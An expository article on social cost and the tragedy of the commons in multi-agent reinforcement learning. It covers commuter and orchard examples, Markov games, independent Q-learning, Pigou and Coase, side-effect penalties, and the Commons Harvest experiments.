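# Social cost and the tragedy of the commons in multi-agent reinforcement learning

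## Learning agents that share an environment

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in the same environment. The tragedy of the commons is an older idea from economics and ecology. People who share a pasture or a fishery can ruin it without anyone wanting to, because whoever takes a little more keeps the whole gain and bears only part of the damage. The harm to other people is the social cost of the act. Learning agents can ruin a shared resource in the same way when each agent's reward depends on what it takes for itself. Researchers have studied this problem in simulated harvesting, in traffic and in pollution, and have tried to prevent it by changing the agents' training objectives or by charging them for the harm they cause.

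A small example from *Social Impact*, a textbook section on the commons problem, shows the whole mechanism in a few lines of arithmetic. One hundred people each choose between driving and walking. Driving gives the driver 10 units of benefit and does 100 units of damage to the air, and that damage falls equally on everyone, 1 unit each. Walking gives the walker 1 unit and damages nothing. Suppose that *k* of the other 99 people drive. A person who joins them gets 10 − 1 − *k*, and a person who walks gets 1 − *k*. The *k* cancels: driving comes out ahead by 8 units (10 minus 1, against 1) whatever the others do. So all 100 drive, and each ends with 10 − 100 = −90. If all had walked, each would have had 1. (The textbook prints the result as 90, but its own figures give a minus sign.)

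People keep switching to driving even after the drivers' gains have disappeared. Once nine people drive, each driver gets 10 − 9 = 1, no more than if nobody drove. Each remaining walker gets −8, and any one of them will still switch because driving raises their payoff to 0.

### A single learner

At each time step, an agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward, but is not told which action was right. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the sum of the rewards it collects over an episode, one run of the task from start to finish. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024) define reinforcement learning as the search for a policy with a high expected return by trying actions and observing what follows.

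Designers usually discount the return by multiplying a reward *t* steps ahead by γ^*t*, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A reward 50 steps away keeps about 8 percent of its value when γ = 0.95 and about 60 percent when γ = 0.99. Albrecht and colleagues stress that γ is part of the goal itself, not just a setting of the algorithm. The choice of γ matters a good deal for shared resources because the damage often comes late. If the driver's own unit of dirty air arrives *d* days after the trip, driving is worth 10 − γ^*d* to the driver, so the already weak reason to walk gets weaker.

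### Several learners: the Markov game

The standard model for several agents is the Markov game, which some authors call a stochastic game. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition function that gives the probability of the next state once all agents have acted, and a separate reward function for each agent. In many versions each agent observes only part of the state. Perolat, Leibo and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, write the expected discounted return of agent *i* as follows (with slightly different symbols):

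$$V_i^{\pi}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, r_i(s_t, a_t) \;\middle|\; a_t \sim \pi,\; s_{t+1} \sim T(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here *s*₀ is the starting state, π is the joint policy (one policy for each agent), *a*ₜ is the joint action (one action from each agent at time *t*), *r*ᵢ is the reward function of agent *i*, and *T* is the transition function. 𝔼 is the average over all the ways the game might unfold.

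The joint action appears twice in this formula, so other agents can lower agent *i*'s return in two ways. A car that blocks the road lowers other people's rewards immediately, through *r*ᵢ, while a car that pollutes the air changes the state, through *T*, and lowers their rewards on later days. The sum, however, contains only agent *i*'s rewards. Damage that agent *i* does to agent *j* lowers *V*ⱼ but does not affect *V*ᵢ unless it comes back to agent *i* through the state or the other agents' reactions. Maximising *V*ᵢ, with any algorithm, therefore does not account for damage that never comes back to agent *i*.

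The 100 commuters' problem is a Markov game with one state and one step. If air quality is the state, and each day's traffic lowers it for the following days, the game lasts many steps.

### Independent learners

The simplest way to train agents in a Markov game is to ignore that it is one. An independent learner uses only its own observations, actions and rewards, and treats the other agents as part of the environment. Independent Q-learning is a common form. Each agent keeps an estimate *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*ᵢ) of the return that follows from taking action *a*ᵢ in state *s*. It mostly picks the action with the highest estimate, sometimes tries one at random, and after each step corrects the estimate:

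$$Q_i(s, a_i) \leftarrow Q_i(s, a_i) + \alpha\left[r_i + \gamma \max_{a'_i} Q_i(s', a'_i) - Q_i(s, a_i)\right]$$

The term in brackets is the gap between the old estimate and a new one, which combines the reward just received with the best estimate for the next state *s*′. The learning rate α sets how much of the gap the agent closes at each step.

Independent learning is attractive because each agent has few actions to compare. Each of the 100 commuters compares two, whereas a central learner choosing for all of them would face 2¹⁰⁰ joint actions, about 10³⁰. Albrecht and colleagues show the effect on a much smaller task, in which two agents collect two items on an 11-by-11 grid and one item needs both agents to lift it. The independent learners, with 6 actions each to explore, improved faster than a central learner with 36 joint actions, and both methods reached the best joint policy. The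 agents in that task had little to gain at each other's expense, and the result shows that learning separately does not by itself produce a tragedy of the commons.

The price is an environment that will not hold still. Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang, in *Independent learning in stochastic games*, point out that classical reinforcement learning assumes a stationary environment, one whose rules stay the same over time, and makes no allowance for other agents that adapt. From the standpoint of agent *i*, the probability of the next state is

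$$T_i(s' \mid s, a_i) \propto \sum_{a_{-i}} T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}) \prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j(a_j \mid s)$$

where *a*₋ᵢ stands for the actions of everyone except agent *i*. The physics in *T* stay fixed. The policies πⱼ of the others sit inside the expression too, and they change with every update.

Suppose all 100 commuters are independent learners who begin by choosing at random, so that about half drive on any day. The average reward is then −40.5 for driving and −48.5 for walking, so the learners shift towards driving. As they do, the reward for driving falls towards −90 and the reward for walking towards −98. Nothing in an individual learner's own data explains the fall. Because the learner now rarely walks, its estimate for walking may still be near −48.5 when its estimate for driving has dropped to −60. It then goes back to walking until a run of low rewards corrects the outdated estimate.

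Lags of this kind make the path of learning hard to predict. Albrecht and colleagues report an analysis by Wunder, Littman and Babes (2010) of an idealised form of independent Q-learning in games with two agents and two actions. In games such as the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other whatever the other does, the learners can behave chaotically and never settle. Their average reward can then be higher than mutual betrayal would give them. Proofs that learning will settle exist only for restricted kinds of games. In the example, the incentive to drive is certain. Independent learners will probably all end up driving and continue to do so, but experiments have to confirm this case by case.

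### Equilibrium, total welfare and the social dilemma

Game theory has a name for the place where such a process would come to rest. A joint policy is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can raise its own expected return by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. In symbols, with *U*ᵢ for the expected return of agent *i* and π₋ᵢ for the policies of the others,

$$U_i(\pi'_i, \pi_{-i}) \le U_i(\pi) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every alternative policy } \pi'_i$$

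Everyone driving is a Nash equilibrium, because a person who walks while the other 99 drive gets −98 instead of −90. It is the only equilibrium in the one-day game, since driving gives each person a higher reward whatever the others do.

The definition of an equilibrium doesn't require it to be good for anyone. The usual measure of how well a group does is total welfare, the unweighted sum of all agents' returns. With *m* drivers, the commuters' total welfare is 100 − 91*m*, because each person who switches from walking to driving gains 8 and lowers the return of each of the other 99 people by 1. Total welfare falls from 100 when nobody drives to −9,000 when everybody does. An unweighted sum ignores how returns are distributed, so returns of 1 and 5 count the same as returns of 3 and 3. That isn't a problem here, because every person is better off when all walk than when all drive.

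In a social dilemma, each agent can gain by acting selfishly, but all do better if all hold back. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017) defines this formally for two players. Policies are cooperative if they maximise the sum of the players' returns, and a game is a social dilemma if no cooperative policies form an equilibrium.

Independent learners can also reach a bad outcome without facing a tragedy of the commons. In the stag hunt, two hunters get 4 each if both hunt the stag and 2 each if both hunt hares. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets 0 and the hare hunter gets 3. Independent learners can easily end up hunting hares, because against a partner who chooses at random, hunting hares yields 2.5 on average and hunting the stag only 2. But this is a coordination problem, which an agreement to hunt the stag solves, because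 neither hunter gains by switching once both have settled on it. Commuters who agree to walk, by contrast, each have a reason to break the agreement that same morning.

Universal walking can be an equilibrium if the game is repeated, because the threat of retaliation can deter cheating. Suppose the commuters meet every day and adopt the rule "walk as long as everyone has walked so far, otherwise drive for ever". Someone who cheats gets 9 today and −90 on every later day, compared with 1 every day for keeping to the rule. Cheating then pays only if γ is below 8/99, about 0.08, which would make the agent extremely short-sighted. *Maintaining cooperation* also allows that a social dilemma may have policies that reach the cooperative payoffs by cooperating along the way and deterring exploitation. However, such policies need a memory of what others did, and in the paper's two test games, agents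 that act only on the current screen image cannot sustain cooperation. The commuters would also all have to notice a single driver, and independent learners would have to discover the rule by trial and error while everyone else was still changing their behaviour.

Most environments in this literature add a further difficulty because no single action counts as cooperating. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, argue that cooperativeness is a property of policies, not of elementary actions. For example, catching one fish is neither selfish nor generous, because whether a fisher is holding back depends on where and how often they fish and on the state of the stock. Leibo and colleagues call Markov games with this property sequential social dilemmas. Agents in these games must learn how to restrain themselves as well as whether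 to do so.

### Taking too much and giving too little

*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) divides social dilemmas into two families. In a commons dilemma, the agents share a common-pool resource, such as a fishery or a groundwater basin, and the risk is that they take too much. Perolat and colleagues define such a resource by two properties. Users can hardly keep one another out, and what one user takes leaves less for the rest. In a public goods dilemma, the group needs something that its members must first pay for, such as a flood wall, and the risk is that they contribute too little, because those who pay nothing still benefit. An agent that does nothing therefore fails to help the group in a public goods dilemma, though it does no harm in a commons dilemma.

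The distinction between public goods and common-pool resources is partly a matter of description. A commuter who walks gives up 9 units of private benefit and supplies 100 units of cleaner air, 1 of which comes back to the commuter. Described this way, the 100 commuters are failing to contribute to a public good, though the numbers are the same. Many common-pool resources do differ in their dynamics. Perolat and colleagues distinguish the stock (the fish in the sea) from the flow (the new fish each year), and the flow depends on the stock. Overuse today reduces what anyone can take tomorrow, and a stock that falls to zero may never recover.

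According to the same paper, agents will keep taking as long as each one's share of the damage from one more unit is smaller than the gain from it. For the commuters, the share is 1 and the gain is 9. This result depends heavily on group size. If the same 100 units of damage fell on only eleven people, each would bear a little over 9, and all of them would choose to walk without any rule or threat. With twelve people, the share would drop to about 8.3 and everyone would drive.

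### Origins of the idea

The economist H. Scott Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, traced most of what people call overfishing to the fact that the sea yields no economic rent, meaning no surplus above the cost of fishing. Where nobody owns the fish, new boats keep coming until that surplus is gone. The ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968) later named the problem in *The Tragedy of the Commons*. In its best-known passage, *Tragedy of Freedom in a Commons*, a herdsman who adds one animal to a shared pasture gains nearly +1 and bears only a fraction of −1, so he adds another, and so does everyone else. With those figures, the group's gain and loss from an extra animal nearly cancel; the ruin comes from damage that grows as the pasture fills. Hardin credited the scenario to an 1833 pamphlet by William Forster Lloyd but, as Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) note,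 did not mention Gordon. Karpoff (2021) calls Hardin's essay influential but conceptually flawed, since Hardin blamed free choice in a finite world and looked mainly to coercion for the cure. Karpoff contrasts it with the earlier literature on property rights, including Gordon's article. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom disputed that the ruin was inevitable.

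## What social cost means

In the example of the 100 commuters, a person who drives instead of walking gains 8 units and takes 1 unit from each of the other 99 people. Those 99 units are the social cost of the trip, which is the harm it does to others. The driver does not bear this harm.

The same idea carries over to a Markov game. Take the policy that agent *i* follows, πᵢ, and some alternative policy, πᵢ⁰, and let the other agents keep their policies π₋ᵢ in both cases. The social cost of πᵢ is the fall in the other agents' returns, less whatever agent *i* pays:

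$$C_i(\pi_i \mid \pi_i^0) = \sum_{j \neq i} \left[ V_j(\pi_i^0, \pi_{-i}) - V_j(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) \right] - P_i$$

*V*ⱼ is agent *j*'s expected return, excluding any compensation to avoid counting it twice. *P*ᵢ is the extra amount agent *i* pays because it follows πᵢ instead of πᵢ⁰. For a single action, the two cases differ only in agent *i*'s action at the current step, and the returns start from the current state. A negative result means the others gain. The formula excludes agent *i*'s own return. Subtracting the harm to the others from agent *i*'s own gain gives the change in total welfare, which for the driver is 8 − 99 = −91.

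The term has other senses. Textbooks usually add the actor's private cost to the cost for everyone else, so the trip has a social cost of 100 because the driver also breathes 1 unit of the dirty air. In routing theory, which studies how traffic spreads over a network, social cost means the sum of everyone's costs in an outcome. When all 100 people drive, that sum is 10,000 units of damage, and "total cost" is a less confusing name for it. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper, 2025) uses the term for harm to others. Each agent is charged a pivot payment, which is the difference between what the others could have had without that agent's claims and what they have with those claims. The paper treats this charge as the agent's social cost. It therefore counts the full charge, while the formula above counts only the part that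 remains unpaid.

### Naming the alternative

The formula gives no number until someone chooses πᵢ⁰. Suppose two warehouse robots share a narrow aisle. Robot A moves slowly, and robot B, stuck behind it, collects goods worth 6. If A stood still, B could not get past and would collect nothing. If A were absent, B would collect 10. Usually, A lets B pass halfway down the aisle, and B collects 8. When A moves slowly, B therefore loses 4 compared with A's absence and 2 compared with A's usual behaviour, but gains 6 compared with A standing still.

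Each of these alternatives has a weakness. Doing nothing is easy to simulate, but its effect depends on where the agent is. Comparing an agent with its usual behaviour excuses bad habits, since a commuter who always drives is counted as doing no harm by driving again. Absence avoids both problems, but requires specifying how long the agent is absent. Ng and colleagues give an example of a factory that makes one perishable unit of a product at each of two time steps. Agent 1 values a unit at 100, agent 2 at 80 and agent 3, who arrives only for the second step, at 60. Nobody wants more than one. If each unit goes to the agent present who values it most, agent 1 takes the first and agent 2 the second, so the others get a total of 80. If agent 1 missed only the first step, agent 2 would take the first unit and agent 1 the second, and the others would still get 80. If agent 1 stayed away for good,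 agents 2 and 3 would get 140. Before any payments, agent 1's presence therefore reduces the others' total reward by 60 compared with permanent absence, but by nothing compared with missing only the first step.

Absence also fails when several agents each do enough to cause the whole harm, because removing any one of them changes nothing.

Social cost also depends on whether the others keep their policies or their actions fixed, because a policy can respond to what others do. Under the rule "walk as long as everyone has walked so far, otherwise drive for ever", one person who drives costs each of the others 1 unit that day and 91 units on every later day. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total for the 99 others is 81,180 units, compared with 99 if their actions stay fixed. Nearly all of the larger figure is damage that the others do to one another in retaliation, and it is debatable whether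 the first driver should be held responsible for it. Neither figure includes the effect of the trip on what the others learn, since learning changes their policies.

### Pigou and Coase on who should pay

The economist Arthur Pigou gave the classic account of unpaid harm in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). He compared an investment's private net product, which goes to the investor, with its social net product, which is what it yields to everyone. For the commuter's trip these are 8 and −91, and the gap between them is the 99 units of harm. Pigou's own examples include a landowner who preserves game and whose rabbits overrun the neighbour's fields, a factory in a residential district, and motor cars that wear out the roads. Changing a contract between buyer and seller does not help in such cases, because the harm falls on a third person. In his view, whoever does the harm should pay, and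 the state could close the gap with taxes on harmful activities and bounties for those that benefit outsiders.

Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, rejected the way this view frames the question. He argued that harm of this kind is reciprocal, because when two activities conflict, protecting one person imposes a loss on the other. In one of his examples, a confectioner's machinery disturbed a doctor next door. Stopping the machines would have protected the doctor but harmed the confectioner. For Coase the task was to avoid the more serious harm, which requires knowing what each side would lose.

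Coase worked the argument out with a cattle-raiser whose steers stray onto a farmer's land. The first steer destroys 1 ton of crops a year, the second 2 more tons, the third 3 more and the fourth 4 more, and a ton is worth 1 dollar. If the cattle-raiser is liable for the damage, keeping a third steer costs 3 dollars in compensation. If the cattle-raiser is not liable, the farmer will offer up to 3 dollars to have the third steer removed, and a cattle-raiser who keeps it gives up that money. Under either rule the third steer stays only if it brings in more than 3 dollars, so the size of the herd does not depend on the law, though the law does affect who ends up richer. (A fence costs 9 dollars, so it is the cheaper remedy once four steers would destroy 10 dollars' worth of crops.)

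The victim may also be the one who should give way. In another of Coase's examples, a crop is worth 12 dollars and costs 10 to grow, and a larger herd raises the damage to the crop from 1 dollar to 3. To complete the example, suppose the larger herd earns the cattle-raiser 4 dollars more than the smaller one. The table shows each side's yearly gain in dollars before any payment between them, with the cattle-raiser's gain from the smaller herd set to zero.

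| | Farmer plants | Farmer leaves the land idle |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller herd | cattle-raiser 0, farmer 1, total 1 | cattle-raiser 0, farmer 0, total 0 |
| Larger herd | cattle-raiser 4, farmer −1, total 3 | cattle-raiser 4, farmer 0, total 4 |

The best outcome is the larger herd next to idle land. Without liability, the farmer and the cattle-raiser reach it even if they don't bargain, because planting would lose the farmer a dollar. With liability but no bargaining, the farmer plants and earns 2 dollars regardless of crop damage, while the cattle-raiser keeps the larger herd and pays 3 dollars in damages. Their combined profit is then 3 dollars, one less than in the best outcome. Bargaining recovers that dollar, because the cattle-raiser would pay anything under 3 dollars to keep the land idle and the farmer would accept anything over 2.

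Without bargaining, the better rule depends on the numbers, so the case does not show that liability is a bad rule. If the larger herd earned only half a dollar more, a cattle-raiser who was not liable would still choose it, the farmer would give up planting, and the total would be half a dollar. Liability would keep the herd small and the total at 1 dollar. When the two can bargain at no cost, both rules lead to the highest total.

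### What the Coase result assumes

The result requires that the parties can find each other, negotiate, write a contract and check that the other side keeps to it, all at no cost. Their rights must also be defined beforehand, because people cannot trade rights that nobody has defined. Coase called costless bargaining a very unrealistic assumption. When bargaining is expensive, the initial assignment of rights affects how much gets produced. Coase compared several imperfect remedies for this case. A single firm could own both the farm and the herd, the government could regulate, or everyone could put up with the harm because each remedy costs more than it saves. Coase thought regulation most likely to help where many people are affected, as with smoke.

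The 100 commuters show why bargaining is harder in large groups. If 99 of them walk, they would together pay up to 99 units to keep the last person from driving, and that person would accept anything above 8. An equal split would cost each walker about 0.08 for a benefit of 1. But each walker does better still if the other 98 pay, so raising the money is itself a public goods dilemma, which Coase's two neighbours do not face. Independent learners are even further from the assumption, because they cannot bargain at all unless the designer adds offers and payments to the game.

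Coase's objection doesn't change the formula for social cost, but it limits what one can conclude from it. When the land is planted, the larger herd does cost the farmer 2 dollars. That doesn't mean the herd should shrink, since the cattle-raiser would lose 4 dollars by shrinking it.

### Sabotage, contests and prices

The formula gives a positive social cost for both sabotage and pollution, because both lower other agents' returns. Pollution harms others as a by-product, while a saboteur benefits from the harm itself. A commuter would still drive if the exhaust hurt nobody, but someone who punctures a rival's tyres to get an empty road gains only because the rival cannot drive. A tragedy of the commons can happen without sabotage, so a positive social cost doesn't show that agents are hostile.

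Losing a fair contest is harder to separate from social cost. Ng and colleagues describe a treasure at the end of a tunnel with room for only one agent, worth 100 to the first agent and 90 to the second. When the first agent takes it, the second loses 90 compared with the first agent's absence, and their mechanism charges the winner that amount. Yet this is the best outcome available. One way to exclude fair contests is to measure losses against what would happen under fair play. If the first agent would win a fair race, the second loses nothing by this measure when the first wins fairly. If the second trips the first and takes the treasure, the first loses 100, the second gains 90, and total welfare falls by 10.

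Effects that run only through prices are mostly transfers. If a new supplier lowers the price of 100 units by 1 each, the established sellers lose 100 and their customers gain 100. The formula correctly gives zero if the sum includes the customers. A simulation that includes the sellers but omits the buyers will wrongly show a net loss. Pigou rejected the claim that an improved production method has a hidden social cost because it devalues competitors' old machines. He concluded that railways should not have to compensate canals and that towns should not hold back electric lighting to protect their gasworks.

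### Side effects of AI systems

In AI safety, a side effect is a change in the surroundings that an AI system's task did not call for, such as a robot breaking a vase as it crosses a room. Side effects and social cost overlap only partly. If nobody wanted the vase, breaking it is a side effect with no social cost. A worker who carries a shared tool around all day, long after finishing with it, may leave the workshop unchanged but imposes a social cost on everyone else who needed the tool that day. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) notes that most methods against side effects try to limit a system's overall impact on its environment, and presents attention to other agents as a complement. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) likewise describes existing work as focused on a single agent's effects on its environment.

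Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, measure the effect on others directly. They quote an earlier remark by Amodei and colleagues that avoiding side effects is a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, and they build a reward from the externality itself. In their basic setting one agent acts until it reaches a final state, and then others act in the world that it has left behind. The learning agent doesn't need to know who these others are. It has a set of possible value functions *V*, each giving the return that someone could expect from a given state, and a probability P(*V*) for each. In one version of the method, the agent's reward on reaching the final state *s*′ is

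$$\alpha_1 \, r_1(s, a, s') + \gamma \, \alpha_2 \sum_{V} P(V) \, \min\left(V(s'), V(s_0)\right)$$

where *r*₁ is the agent's original reward and *s*₀ is the state in which it started. The weights α₁ and α₂, which Alamdari and colleagues call caring coefficients, set how much the agent's own reward and the others' prospects count. The alternative here is the world as the agent found it. Because of the minimum, the agent loses reward for leaving others worse off but earns nothing extra for leaving them better off.

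This measure can disagree with the formula for social cost. Suppose the value functions belong to two people, each with probability ½, who both expect a return of 10 at the start. The agent leaves one with 4 and the other with 18. Their total return rises by 2, so the social cost is −2. The *Be Considerate* reward counts the 18 as only 10, so its weighted sum falls from 10 to 7. A gain for one person cannot cancel a loss for another, which many people will find closer to the ordinary idea of harm. *Be Considerate* also offers a version based only on whoever would be worst off.

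When agents act at the same time, the learner's reward includes a weighted share of the others' expected rewards at every step. An agent that holds on to a tool then loses reward while the others wait. In both settings, the method assumes that the other agents follow fixed policies and that the learner has reasonable estimates of what they value. Neither assumption holds for 100 commuters who are all learning at once and see only their own rewards.

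In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) survey the risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. Under side effects, they mention companies that pollute while maximising profit, and a proposal to subtract a penalty for impact from an AI system's reward. They write that how to measure impact "remains a major open question". They mean the impact of an AI system in general, but Ng and colleagues read the question as one about harm among several agents, and offer their charges as a partial answer. One important limitation is that the charges depend on each agent reporting what it stands to gain or lose.

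### Harm that the formula can miss

A driver who pays a tax of 99 units has a social cost of zero because the driver has borne the cost of the pollution. The other commuters still breathe the dirty air, and they aren't compensated unless they receive the money. Even full compensation may not maximize total welfare. When the cattle-raiser pays the farmer for every ton of ruined crops and the two never bargain, the social cost of the herd is zero, but total welfare is a dollar below its maximum because the farmer keeps planting a crop that would be better left unplanted.

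The sum leaves out people who have no reward in the game. If 50 schoolchildren beside the road each lose 1 unit per car but have no reward in the game, the formula still gives 99 for each trip, although the harm is 149. The usual fix is to add them as agents that have a reward but take no actions. Ng and colleagues suggest representing a common resource pool this way, with a reward that depends on how much the others consume. Alamdari and colleagues want agents to consider passive processes such as climate and waterways. Someone has to write the reward for such an agent, which requires judging whose welfare should count.

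A measure of social cost can also miss harm that comes late. Pigou described tenant farmers who, as their lease ran out, took so much from the soil that yields stayed low for years, which hurt the owner and whoever farmed the land next. In Ng and colleagues' construction, every agent has a planning horizon and assigns no value to anything beyond it. An agent that looks 50 steps ahead puts no value on a treasure 100 steps away, so if another agent destroys the treasure, the first agent reports no loss and the other pays nothing. Alamdari and colleagues avoid part of this problem because their value functions cover what happens after the acting agent has finished.

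Discounting has a milder version of the same effect, because it gives late damage less weight but still counts it. Researchers can measure the harm with a longer horizon or a higher discount factor than the agents use in learning, and they have good reason to do so for a fish stock that takes many steps to recover.

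## Why independent learners exhaust a shared resource

The usual explanation of the tragedy of the commons among learning agents has four premises. Three of them already hold for the commuters: one agent gets the gain, all agents share the damage, and each agent learns only from its own return. The fourth is that no agent can save the stock by holding back alone, which Perolat and colleagues say is true even of an especially clever agent that sees the trap.

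That fourth premise depends on what the others do. The next boat may catch a fish that one boat leaves in the sea, so restraint saves fish only if the other boats hold back too. Group size also matters, as it did for the commuters. *Towards a Cybernetic Foundation for Natural Resource Governance* (2018) traces this point to the economist Mancur Olson. *Cooperation, Competition, and Common Pool Resources in Mean Field Games* (2025), which models very large populations, describes the danger as especially serious when people believe that their influence is negligible.

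Overuse does not always exhaust a shared resource. *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games* (Vahmian and Paarporn, 2026) analyses several populations that draw on one resource, each with a decision-maker who sets how much that population extracts. The resource level at equilibrium falls as the number of populations grows, but under some conditions it never reaches zero.

### The term missing from the learning rule

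Many learning algorithms adjust a policy by following a gradient, the direction in which a small change raises the return fastest. Write θᵢ for the parameters of agent *i*'s policy, for instance the weights of a neural network. An independent learner updates them like this:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \alpha \, \nabla_{\theta_i} V_i$$

A learner that served the whole group would follow the gradient of total welfare, which has an additional term:

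$$\nabla_{\theta_i} \sum_{j} V_j = \nabla_{\theta_i} V_i + \sum_{j \neq i} \nabla_{\theta_i} V_j$$

The last sum describes how a small change in agent *i*'s policy alters the other agents' returns. If agent *i* bears no cost itself, the negative of this sum is the social cost of the change. The independent learner leaves this sum out, so agent *i* would take the same step even if the harm to the others doubled.

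Q-learning does not follow this gradient, but its update rule also includes only agent *i*'s reward *r*ᵢ. Leaving out the other agents' rewards does no harm when both gradients point the same way, as they roughly do when two agents must lift an item together, but it matters when an action that raises *V*ᵢ lowers the sum.

In one of the test games in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), pulling a lever rewards only another agent. Selfish learners earn nothing in this game because pulling the lever doesn't increase their own return. *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2024) accounts for other agents' rewards by combining an individual and a collective training objective into one adjusted gradient. This requires access to every agent's rewards, and independent learners have only their own.

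Independent learners also ignore that the other agents are learning, and that what agent *i* does today shapes what they will do later. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) trains agents to account for this influence in a two-player game in which someone has to clean up pollution before apples can be picked. These agents got markedly higher returns than earlier methods when they played each other, partly because they learned to freeze each other less often with a beam. They also exploited naive learners, so they were still selfish. The result suggests that selfish rewards alone do not force a bad outcome between two players. One agent among a hundred would probably have much less influence over what the rest learn.

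### A toy case

Suppose one extra unit of harvest gives the taker 1 but reduces the group's future harvests by *c*, with the loss split equally over *n* agents. The taker loses *c*/*n*, for a net gain of 1 − *c*/*n*, while total welfare changes by 1 − *c*. Taking the extra unit therefore benefits the taker and hurts the group whenever *c* lies between 1 and *n*.

With *c* = 4.5, four agents hold back and five do not:

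| Number of agents | Taker's share of the damage | Taker's net gain | Change in total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| 4 | 1.125 | −0.125 | −3.5 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −3.5 |
| 7 | 0.64 | 0.36 | −3.5 |

If all five agents take an extra unit, each gains 0.1 from its own decision but loses 0.9 from each of the other four agents' decisions, for a net loss of 3.5.

The learning rule gives the same answer. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that agent *i* takes the extra unit. Its expected return is then

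$$V_i = p_i - \frac{c}{n} \sum_{j} p_j$$

The slope of *V*ᵢ in *p*ᵢ is 1 − *c*/*n*, or +0.1 with five agents, so the learner raises *p*ᵢ until it always takes. The slope of total welfare in *p*ᵢ is −3.5, because it also includes the effect on the other four agents, −3.6. If the learner included that term, it would lower *p*ᵢ instead.

This example is illustrative, not fitted to data. In a real commons, *c* is not constant because it depends on how many apples are left. Taking one apple from a full patch barely reduces the group's future harvest, but taking the last one prevents any more from growing there.

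### Twelve agents in an orchard

Perolat and colleagues ran the founding experiment in a simulated orchard they called the Commons Game. Later work usually calls such environments Commons Harvest or Harvest. Agents move around a grid and collect apples, which grow back faster when more uncollected apples are nearby. An empty spot with more than four apples within two squares has a 10 percent chance of growing a new one at each step. With one or two apples nearby, the chance is 1 percent, so the average wait rises from 10 steps to 100. With none nearby, nothing grows for the rest of the 1,000-step episode.

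Agents also carry a time-out beam that removes any agent it hits from the game for 25 steps. The beam brings no reward to the agent that fires it and no direct penalty to the target, but the target can't collect apples while it is gone, and the shooter loses a little time aiming.

Perolat and colleagues first trained one agent alone, on a map small enough that it could use up the whole resource by harvesting carelessly. Its returns rose steadily, and it learned to harvest efficiently without destroying the supply. They then placed twelve agents on a larger map. Each learned independently through deep Q-learning, which follows the Q-learning rule but uses a neural network to estimate the values.

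Apples were plentiful for roughly the first 900 episodes. The agents began by moving at random and eating any apples they came across. They gradually learned to head for the denser patches and stopped using the beam, which seemed to give them no benefit.

The agents then became so good at collecting apples that the trees had no time to recover, and the harvest collapsed. At the low point, the orchard was bare about 500 steps into an episode, and the agents gathered less than half as many apples per episode as when they moved at random. Every agent's return fell because they were all getting better at harvesting, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning a falling return suggests that something is wrong with the training.

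From about episode 1,500 the harvest recovered, and it eventually went slightly past its original level.

### Recovery by removing one another

When apples were scarce, the agents learned that hitting a rival with the beam left more for themselves, and they kept doing this even when apples were fairly plentiful. The stock held up because several agents were in time-out at any moment and fewer were harvesting, not because the agents had learned to share. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents' policies were much less sustainable.

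Fighting can help a commons in two ways. It reduces the number of harvesters, which relieves pressure on the stock even if the remaining agents are as greedy as before. It can also give one agent sole use of an area, which changes that agent's incentive because it then bears all the damage it does, as in the first row of the table above.

The effect of ownership is clearer in a further experiment, where only one of the twelve agents had the beam. That agent learned to keep the others out of a territory and maintained a healthy stock of apples inside it, while the other eleven generally stripped the rest of the map. The agent with the beam roamed over a smaller area than the others and collected more apples.

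Ownership of this kind led to inequality. Perolat and colleagues built maps with walled regions and gave every agent the beam. Where a region had a single entrance, the first agent to learn how to defend it could take most of the rewards for a long time. On a map where one region was richer, the other agents never caught up. Where the regions had several entrances or no walls, learning first gave no such advantage. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a set of fast test environments, includes this contrast as three versions of the game: an open orchard, one with rooms that a single agent can defend, and one whose rooms have two entrances and need two defenders.

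The recovery also fell short of the best available outcome. Perolat and colleagues took policies from late in training and compared groups with different numbers of agents that used the beam. They found that the agents now faced a different dilemma. Each agent did better by using the beam, whatever the others did, so the equilibrium was for all twelve to use it, but the group would have collected the most if only five had.

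The measured harm from fighting also depends on the reward rules. In the version of Harvest used in *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation*, an agent loses 1 apple's worth of reward when it fires and 50 when it is hit. Under these rules, keeping the peace through constant shooting would greatly reduce the group's total reward.

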